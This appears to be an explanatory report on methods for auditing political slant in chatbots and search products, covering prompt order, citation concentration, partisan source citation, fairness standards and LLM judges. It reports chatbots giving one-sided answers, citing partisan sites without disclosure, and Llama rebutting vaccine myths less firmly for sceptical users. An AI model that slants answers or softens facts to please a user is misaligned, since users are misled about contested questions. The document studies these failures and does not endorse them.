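With 100 independent answers to each version, the margin of error is about 7 points for the average and 13 for the difference. The effect of prompt order is therefore well established, but the average preference for A exceeds 50% by only slightly more than its margin of error.

The 57.5% average describes the model's behavior when both wordings are weighted equally, but people may use one more often than the other. If A is the incumbent and 90% of people type that name first, the public will see A first in 67.5% of answers.

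Five names can appear in 120 different orders. Five rotations of the list are enough to put each name in each position once, but most names keep the same neighbours. Random shuffling avoids that if the sample is large. An auditor who gives a model several documents to summarise should vary their order in the same way, since the model may draw more on whichever comes first.

### Sources as input and text as output

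Kulshrestha and colleagues measured how much of the lean in Twitter's search results came from the matching tweets and how much came from their ranking. For a chatbot with web search, an auditor can treat the retrieved pages as the input and the written answer as the output. The auditor must score both on the same scale, such as the share of words supporting the charge minus the share opposing it, which runs from −1 to +1.

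Suppose the chatbot retrieved five pages that score 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, so the input score is their mean, 0.10. It then writes the first answer in the table above, which has an unweighted score of 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 and a position-weighted score of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. The answer gives the charge slightly less space than the pages do, which lowers the score by 0.10, but the order of its sentences adds 0.32. The total shift is therefore 0.22 towards the charge.

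This calculation requires an input that the auditor can see. When the chatbot answers without searching, the input is its training data, which companies seldom disclose and which would be too large to score. When it does search, the product may display only the pages it cites, although the model may have read others. If it retrieved ten balanced pages and cited the five that favour the charge, an auditor who took the cited pages as the input would wrongly attribute the chatbot's bias to the web. Even a complete list of retrieved pages doesn't show what the search tool left out. In such cases the auditor can report the lean of the cited sources next to the lean of the text, but can't say how much of the text's lean the model added. The model's contribution is easiest to separate from that of the sources when the auditor supplies the documents, as Lai and colleagues did with three news articles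 per question.

### Parties and issues before the 2024 elections

An auditor who can't see the input can compare the output with an outside benchmark. Damião, Almeida and colleagues did this for the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026). They measured salience, meaning how often search results and model answers named each political camp or issue.

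In the week before the European election on 9 June 2024, automated browsers in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal sent neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers also put longer questions to Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT-4o, which could not. They repeated this before the US election on 5 November, with searches from 15 locations. In total, they collected 4,358 pages of search results but far fewer chatbot answers (the paper gives both 205 and 174). They extracted the names of politicians, parties and ideologies, and sorted the European ones into five families from the radical left to the radical right.

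All four search engines and ChatGPT named the radical right more often than any other party family in Europe. The radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 32 percentage points above its share of the vote in 2019, 30 points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. The last gap is smaller because news outlets had also covered the radical right out of proportion to its support. ChatGPT also named the radical right more than votes or polls would predict, but not more than media coverage would. It gave the Greens more mentions than most of the benchmarks would predict.

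Whether ChatGPT over-represented the radical right depends on the benchmark. Past election results give more weight to established parties, polls give more weight to parties that are popular that week, and media coverage reproduces any imbalance in the news. The finding that Google over-represented the radical right is more robust because it holds against all three benchmarks.

Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, so a headline about how to stop the far right counts as a mention of the far right, as does one that praises it. The researchers argue that visibility affects votes whatever the tone, and cite earlier research in support, but their figures are not evidence that Google's results were favourable. The percentages cover only results that named somebody, which ranged from 7% of results for Bing in Europe to 59% for Google in the United States. The search engines are hard to compare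 with the chatbots because the researchers examined only headlines and web addresses for the search engines, but the full text for the chatbots.

American results named both parties at similar rates, so the researchers also classified issues by whether surveys showed they mattered more to Republican or Democratic voters. Among Google's classified results, 83% concerned issues that mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which was important to voters generally, reduced the figure to 62%, so the decision about whether to count that one issue changed the result by 21 percentage points. ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public.

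### How concentrated are the citations?

A chatbot can cite many pages and still depend on a few outlets. The usual measure of this is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If *n* outlets receive *x*₁ to *x*ₙ citations, and *x̄* is the average number, then

G = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The Gini index of citations per outlet is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one of many outlets gets nearly all of them. For five outlets with 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 citations, the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of outlets sum to 40 and the denominator is 2 × 25 × 2 = 100, so the index is 0.40. Two outlets with five citations each have an index of 0 even though the reader gets fewer sources, so an auditor also needs the number of outlets.

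Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, reported both. Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, they asked three models with web search for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and US tariffs, and searched Google News for the same topics. They used the models' developer interfaces (APIs).

| System | Links returned | Different outlets per topic |
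|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,657 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude drew on significantly fewer outlets than Google News, but the difference for Gemini was not significant. Adjusting for the number of links did not change the results. Only GPT-4o-mini had a significantly higher Gini index, so Claude's links came from fewer outlets but were not clearly spread less evenly among them.

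Minici and colleagues also scored the outlets' politics using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-4o-mini and Claude linked to more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, and Gemini to slightly more left-leaning ones. These comparisons are relative to Google News, so if Google News itself leaned left, a model to its right could still be in the centre.

The reliability results also depended on the choice of ratings. Claude's outlets were slightly less factual than those in Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check's scores, but all three models' outlets were more reliable than Google News's according to a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain. This may be partly because Claude often linked to government bodies and campaigning organisations, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch, which are hard to grade on a scale for newspapers.

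Business arrangements may also affect prominence. The researchers listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships, and found that GPT-4o-mini ranked them higher and gave them a larger share of its links than the other systems did. A partnership may simply give the model access to articles that other publishers withhold, so this doesn't establish that OpenAI rewards its partners. Partnerships also didn't guarantee prominence. *The Guardian*, which had announced one that February, featured less in the models' lists than in Google News.

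All these results come from a request for a bare list of links, so they show which outlets the models selected but not how much the models would have used each one in a written answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, came closer to ordinary use by entering 712 questions about politics, health and the environment on the websites of four chatbots and collecting the sources cited in the answers. The Gini index was 0.65 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot. Across all four, the 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of websites received only one. The index can therefore be high even when the list of sources is very long.

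Spreading citations widely doesn't ensure that the sources are good. Copilot spread its citations most evenly, but software for detecting AI-written text flagged 27.8% of its sources, compared with 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These shares are probably too low, because the software missed about three in ten articles in a test on websites known for AI-generated content. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the flagged pages were wrong.

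### What Google's AI Overviews cite

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its search results, so researchers can compare the two directly. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending US queries to Google from 13 March to 21 April 2026, using a fresh browser each time. Google wrote a summary for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 7.5% for those about politics. Just over half of the queries were about sport, and only 162 of the 7,583 summaries were about politics, so most of the findings concern uncontested subjects.

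The researchers scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Sources in the summaries averaged 0.73, and links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But people don't pay equal attention to every result on a page. When the researchers compared sources query by query, whether the summary's sources scored higher than the search results depended on how far down the page they included results.

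| Links compared | AI Overview sources | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Somebody who reads only the top results would therefore find sources slightly more credible than the summary's. Much of the summaries' advantage over the whole first page comes from citing fewer social media and similar platforms, which supplied 49.9% of the page's links but only 14.2% of the summaries' sources. Weighting links by position had the same effect as cutting the list short. The search results scored higher when each link counted half as much as the one above it, and the summaries scored higher when each counted 80% as much. The index covered only about 60% of the summaries' sources and 49% of the other links.

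On average, 29.8% of the websites that a summary cited did not appear on the first page of search results. An auditor who treated those results as the summary's input would have the wrong set of pages. The summaries' citations were also less concentrated, with the five most common websites supplying 20% of citations and 47% of search results. Minici and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the baseline was Google News, which contains news outlets rather than a large share of social media. Whether citations are more concentrated than Google's results can therefore depend on which Google product is the baseline.

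Xu and colleagues then tested whether the sources supported the text. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. It found support for 89.0%. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Xu and colleagues label the 7.0% "omitted", but these claims are in the answer and missing from the sources, which is the reverse of selective omission.

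The 11.0% figure for claims without proper support is probably too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media posts, and weather pages had often changed by the time they saved them. If social media sources had supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. For politics, the grader found support for 93.7% of claims.

An answer can be unbalanced even if its sources fully support it. The one-sided reply about the congestion charge could cite the city's review for every sentence and pass this test in full. To detect what the reply leaves out, an auditor would need a reference list of points drawn from the cited pages.

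### Partisan sites that look like local news

A citation gives a claim authority, so it matters whether readers can tell who is behind the source. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results of an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The audit, which Politico published on 25 September 2026, concerned "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. NewsGuard took six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions based on their recent coverage of candidates and issues in the midterm elections. It put the questions to seven chatbots and collected 168 answers, or 24 per chatbot if divided equally.

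The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer noted that such a source was partisan. The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for both Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so ChatGPT cited such a site in 17 and Grok in 7, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Copilot and Claude differ by only one answer.

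In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source cited in the text, and the other sources appeared only in a list at the end. An auditor who pooled all the links would have missed this difference in prominence.

NewsGuard chose subjects that the partisan sites had recently covered, and there may have been little other reporting on local races, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. The test shows what can happen when such material is available, but not how often a typical voter would encounter it. To estimate that, an auditor would need questions from real voters, chosen without looking at the sites first.

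Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts pointed out that the left-leaning sites published far more often, which may explain the gap better than any political bias in the chatbots. In the input and output formula, the input may already have leaned left. Testing this would require counting the relevant articles from each side that the chatbots could have retrieved.

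NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This interest casts little doubt on the counts, because anyone with the saved answers could check whether a link appears in them. It gives more reason to question NewsGuard's choice of sites and questions, and the conclusion that readers need labels.

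### Asking for a ranking outright

A user can also ask a chatbot to rank people directly. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how chatbots had answered a request to rank the last five US presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. According to the letters, three of six chatbots had put Donald Trump last and one had refused to answer. Bailey considered the rankings misleading because of both Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. He demanded internal records from the companies.

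One answer from each chatbot is weak evidence of bias, because the next answer might have a different order. If the five that answered had ordered the presidents at random, at least three would have put Trump last about 6% of the time, and at least three would have put the same president last, whoever it was, about 29% of the time. Chatbots also learn from overlapping texts, so three similar answers are not independent findings.

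The request doesn't define what counts as good or bad on antisemitism. Bailey's examples concern policy towards Israel and its neighbours. A chatbot might instead weigh a president's public remarks, or the number of antisemitic incidents in the United States during each term, and get a different order without making a factual error. The request also requires a complete ranking, even if the model's information barely distinguishes two of the presidents.

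A better test would repeat the request many times, name the five presidents in rotated orders, and ask for "worst to best" as often as "best to worst". If the same president appeared at the end of the list under both instructions, the cause would be position rather than judgement. The auditor could also specify a criterion, such as public remarks, and see whether the order changed. A president ranked worst in most answers under every wording would have a stable place in the model's ranking. Even that would show only how the chatbot responds when asked to rank the presidents, and a user who asks what they did about antisemitism may get an answer without a ranking.

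## Who decides whether an answer is slanted?

To judge slant from a count of words or missing points, someone must first decide what a fair count would be. Suppose a chatbot gives 75% of its words about the congestion charge to arguments in favour of it. An auditor who thinks both sides deserve equal space will call the answer strongly slanted. Another may think the case for the charge is three times as well supported and call the answer fair. An auditor who trusts the residents' judgement may ignore the word count and ask how many supporters and opponents found the answer acceptable. The result also depends on who scores the answer, since experts, ordinary users and language models can disagree even when they apply the same standard.

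### Rival standards of fairness

Equal coverage requires an answer to present each side at similar length and with similar care. An auditor can apply it without deciding who is right, so supporters and opponents of the charge can agree on an answer's score. It also guards against experts' errors, because an answer must still present views that most of them reject. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, cite John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". But the standard doesn't determine which views count as sides. If a city has three parties, a taxi drivers' union and a group that wants to ban cars altogether, the auditor still has to decide which of them should get equal space.

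The case for covering views in proportion to the evidence is that most readers want to know what is true. If fifty careful trials find that a medicine works and one small trial finds that it doesn't, an answer that gives the two findings equal space misleads, even if every sentence is accurate. Presenting a settled question as an open debate is called false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) notes that research on science communication has long warned that false balance weakens the public's sense of what scientists agree on. But somebody has to assess the evidence, and evidence can't settle questions of value, such as whether cleaner air in a city centre is worth more traffic for people who live beside the ring road.

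Acceptability leaves the decision to the people who disagree. Stray and colleagues give it a precise form. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval an answer gets from the two sides, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor discards an answer if another one gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the most neutral of them is the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Take four invented answers about the congestion charge:

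| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only arguments for the charge | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Both sides, with a verdict for the charge | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Both sides, no verdict | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The refusal treats both sides identically, but both sides prefer the answer with no verdict, so the refusal is ruled out. Of the other three answers, the one with no verdict has the smallest gap between the sides.

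Stray and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, and that one source everybody trusts is better than rival sources for rival camps. The standard also works in any country, because it doesn't require a left and a right. To test it, they took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered in its default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side. The balanced answers were most often the most neutral, with an average gap in approval of less than 5%. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers written for the rater's own side.

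In the same study, participants rated answers for approval, bias, fairness and whether their own view appeared. These ratings correlated so strongly that they seem to measure a single attitude. Someone who rates an answer as fair may therefore mean little more than that they liked it.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) instead judge chatbots by their effect on readers. Their benchmark is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses a policy before answering again. In an experiment with 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals, conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tended to move opinion in the same direction as earlier polls had. However, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans as the polls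 had. This approach is appealing because people need only agree that the polls were fair, whatever the outcome. But more than half of the proposals concerned chatbots themselves, and poll organisers also have to choose what goes into the balanced material.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no standard can achieve true neutrality, partly because the moderate views between left and right are also a political position. This is a good reason not to treat the midpoint of a scale as correct by definition. An auditor can still measure slant by stating a standard and showing that one chatbot departs from it further than another.

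### Facts, values and false balance

Stray and colleagues contrast the questions "Is climate change occurring?" and "Do you favor carbon taxes?" The standards' instructions differ greatly for the first question but are similar for the second.

| Standard | Is climate change occurring? | Do you favour carbon taxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | Half the answer for those who deny it | Half the answer for each side |
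| Proportion to evidence | Almost all of the answer on the evidence that it is | Evidence on emissions and costs, but no ruling on how to weigh them |
| Acceptability | Whatever believers and doubters both approve of, accurate or not | Usually a short case for each side |

On whether the climate is changing, proportion to evidence is the right standard. Equal coverage produces false balance, and acceptability may produce an answer vague enough to offend nobody. On carbon taxes, proportion to evidence helps with only part of the answer, because two people who accept the same forecast of emissions and prices can still disagree about what present households owe to future ones. Stray and colleagues excluded purely factual disputes, so their results don't support using approval to judge answers to the climate question.

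Cheon tested whether models give false balance when a user sounds doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B answered questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, with user messages ranging from neutral to strongly sceptical. On climate, none of the three backed away from the consensus. Llama's rate of phrases asserting the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, while its hedging and false-balance phrases hardly changed. But Llama rebutted vaccine myths somewhat less firmly when the user was sceptical. These are small, older models. Phrase counts are also a crude measure, since an answer can assert the consensus twice and still spend half its length on the doubters. Cheon partly addressed this by having a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

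Many contested questions mix facts with values. The answer to "Has the congestion charge worked?", for example, depends on traffic counts and also on whose losses matter. An auditor can split a chatbot's answer into claims, check the factual ones against the evidence, and check that competing value judgements get equal coverage. This won't satisfy everyone, because opposing camps often disagree about which claims are factual, but critics can see which classification they would have to change to reach a different verdict.

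### Experts and ordinary readers as scorers

Experts are best suited to score the factual claims. Unlike most residents, a transport economist can tell whether an answer about road charges leaves out the most reliable study. But the economist has no more authority than anyone else on the value judgements, and the members of a small panel may happen to share a political outlook. An auditor who uses experts should therefore recruit them from more than one political camp and publish their scores separately before averaging them.

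Ordinary users can report whether an answer seems slanted to its intended audience. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood and Stanford's Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans then compared anonymous answers head to head, making 180,126 evaluations.

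On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Participants saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Participants saw the second-strongest left-leaning slant in models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Republicans perceived more slant than Democrats did, but both saw it in the same direction, so the finding is hard to attribute to one party's resentment of technology companies.

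Participants perceived one answer from an Alibaba model as left-leaning. It argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers who know a debate well may notice such omissions, but perceived slant is a poor way to detect them on unfamiliar subjects. Comparing two answers helps somewhat, because one may contain what the other lacks.

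The researchers also asked models to be neutral, and participants found these answers less biased and more trustworthy. Hall acknowledges that answers users consider neutral may not be factually correct, and that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. For example, an answer that presents every proposed reform as finely balanced may suit people who oppose change.

Sorting people by party can also hide disagreements within parties. Stray and colleagues instead sorted their 7,434 participants by their position on each issue, so a Republican who supported legal abortion was grouped with other supporters of legal abortion. By this measure, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama still leaned liberal overall, while the direction of Grok's lean varied by issue.

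### The developers' own tests

Surveys of this size are expensive, so the companies mostly use LLM judges. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of different political slants for each of 100 topics. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

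GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults. An answer could be faulted for dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own or refusing without a valid reason. The fifth fault, "asymmetric coverage", is OpenAI's measure of selective omission. It applies when an answer emphasises one perspective or omits others "in domains where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. This definition requires balance only between legitimate views, which avoids false balance but leaves OpenAI to decide which views are legitimate.

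The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common faults. Answers to charged liberal questions were less objective than answers to charged conservative ones, but the five questions on a topic differ in more than slant. For example, the mildly liberal question about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mildly conservative one asks for the biggest costs of an open border, so a model that responds with a list of costs may just be answering the question.

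OpenAI also applied the method to real use and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses are not about politics. If 3.9% were political, the share Zu found in public conversation logs, then 0.01% of all responses would equal about 0.26% of the political ones. A judge that misses most biased answers would also produce a low figure. The test left out web search, so it did not measure bias in the choice of sources.

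Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair was a request for the same kind of text from two opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers together. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. In November 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

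Pairing is a good design because each answer serves as the standard for the other. But the score rates the pair, while a user sees only one answer. Two equally one-sided essays pass the test, and only 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers acknowledged opposing views. When a pair fails, the score doesn't show which side was treated worse. The test also doesn't establish what a model would tell a resident who neutrally asks whether the congestion charge has worked. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without hidden instructions but ran Claude, Grok and Llama with the ones from their consumer products, and Claude's include a request to be even-handed.

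### How far can auditors trust an LLM judge?

In both tests, a company used its own model to grade its own models. A judge model may give higher grades to answers written in its own style, or share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Using judges from different developers partly addresses this. Anthropic regraded a sample with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On even-handedness, GPT-5's grades matched those of the original grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 92% of the time, and Opus 4.1's matched them 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

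These figures are less impressive than they look. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes. The disagreements may be more informative. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders evidently interpreted "even-handed" differently.

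Only a comparison with human coding can show whether an LLM judge applies the standard as people would. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three LLM judges and three human annotators rate the same 200 items. The judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.79 on average and the humans' at 0.77, so the judges agreed with each other about as well as the humans did. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared LLM ratings with human ratings directly. On 100 answers that its LLM judges had found hard to agree on, their average ratings of left-right slant correlated at 0.626 with the average ratings of three volunteers. The judges' ratings therefore account for about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings, which is enough to show a broad trend but not to classify single answers.

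Correlation ignores a constant error. If a judge placed every answer one point too far left, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the humans' scores, but the audit would give the wrong answer to "does this chatbot lean left?" Auditors validating a judge should therefore report the average difference between its scores and the humans' as well as the correlation.

An auditor can blind scorers by hiding information that might sway them, such as which model wrote an answer, which condition it belongs to and what other scorers thought of it. For the congestion charge, the auditor could replace the names of the cities and parties with letters, to keep a judge from being harsher about one party's charge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares how models treat two countries in a conflict, tested this by having two LLM judges rescore some pairs of answers with the countries' identities masked.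 The scores changed only slightly. Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' assessments, and agreed reasonably well with the main judge. Even with names masked, a judge may recognise a country from its history, or a party from its arguments.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a judge flags 20% of a chatbot's answers as one-sided. Human coders have checked a separate sample and found that it flags 85% of the answers that really are one-sided (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of those that are balanced (its specificity). If θ is the true rate of one-sided answers, the flagged rate should be

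flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%

In a set of 1,000 answers, 133 of them one-sided, the judge would flag about 113 of the one-sided answers and about 87 of the 867 balanced ones. Over two-fifths of those 200 flags would be false alarms, because balanced answers are so much more common.

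The correction also shows how uncertain the result is. If the judge scored 1,000 independent answers, the 20% would have the usual margin of error of 2.5 points. If the human-coded sample contained 100 one-sided and 100 balanced answers, and we include the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity, as Lee and colleagues do, the corrected rate has a margin of about 7.7 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%. Having the judge score a million more answers would reduce the margin only to 6.9 points. Coding 170 balanced and 30 one-sided answers instead of 100 of each would reduce it to 6.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

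Comparing two chatbots is riskier because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose the judge flags 20% of chatbot A's answers and 24% of chatbot B's. With the error rates above, the corrected figures are 13.3% and 18.7%, so B looks worse. But if B's blunt style triggers more false alarms, and the judge's specificity for B is only 0.80, then B's true rate is 0.04 / 0.65, or 6.2%, which is lower than A's.

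Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of the judge's quality known as Youden's J, so a low J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. J was 0.75 in the example, but when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Fiedler advises checking J separately for each model being compared before trusting a shared correction.

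An audit of slant should also measure the judge's accuracy separately for each side. A chatbot might omit the left's main argument in 20% of answers and the right's in another 20%. If the judge has no false alarms but catches 90% of the omissions affecting the left and only 70% of those affecting the right, it will report rates of 18% and 14%, making a balanced chatbot look biased against the left. Even a perfect correction only brings the judge's results into line with the human coders' labels, so if the coders all came from one political camp, the corrected figures would reflect that camp's idea of balance.

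### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%.

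The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these conditions step by step. The last step also excluded questions on which one party's voters mostly reject the position assigned to them, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

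| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | Similar | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

The 80% figure therefore describes GPT-5.5 under conditions that few users impose. The word limit alone accounts for a drop of about 18 points. The *Post* also told the model not to give "the essay" a title. That instruction may have affected the result by suggesting a kind of writing that argues for one side, but the measured effect was within the margin of error.

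But a balanced answer can fit within a short limit. "The charge cut traffic in the centre by 15%, but ring-road traffic rose by 8% and shops sold 4% less" takes 20 words, and Gemini presented both sides nearly every time under the same limit. Brevity also can't explain why the answers leaned left. The *Post* assigned 180 labels to the six models, or 30 each, so GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer. If the model had dropped a side at random when space was short, a split at least that favourable to the left would occur less than once in a million tries. The fringe questions inflate this imbalance, but they probably don't explain all of it. With those questions and all the instructions removed, 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only and at most about 3% were right-only.

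An answer can also mention both sides and still favor one. In the replication, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescored the answers more strictly, and 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance. The limit therefore greatly exaggerated how often GPT-5.5 leaves a side out, but even without the limit, GPT-5.5 still tended to give more weight to the left.

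The *Post*'s scoring rewards equal coverage of both sides, which is a problem on the conquest question. Gemini scored better there because it was the only model to offer an argument in favour of conquest, that it could strengthen the US economy. The other models counted as one-sided because they offered none. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so balance would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. That objection is reasonable for those questions, but it doesn't apply to the death penalty, which a majority of Americans support and which both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against.

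Other methods have produced different results for the same brands. Researchers for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two multiple-choice political quizzes. Arya scored as the most conservative on one and as far right as the scale allowed on the other. Yet half of its answers in the *Post*'s test were left-only. Grok had moved to the right on the first Brookings quiz since earlier tests, but scored as an "establishment liberal" on the second. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when the firm Forum AI found bias in Grok's answers about elections and world affairs, it was mainly towards the right. The tests used different versions of the chatbots, so some of the differences may reflect real changes in the models. But a quiz measures which option a model picks when forced to choose,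 and a model can pick a conservative option and still write a paragraph of liberal arguments.

### Neutrality in federal procurement

A July 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sought to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". These aims can conflict. A truth-seeking answer about whether the climate is changing must cover each view in proportion to the evidence for it, but a reader who doubts that evidence may regard the answer as ideological.

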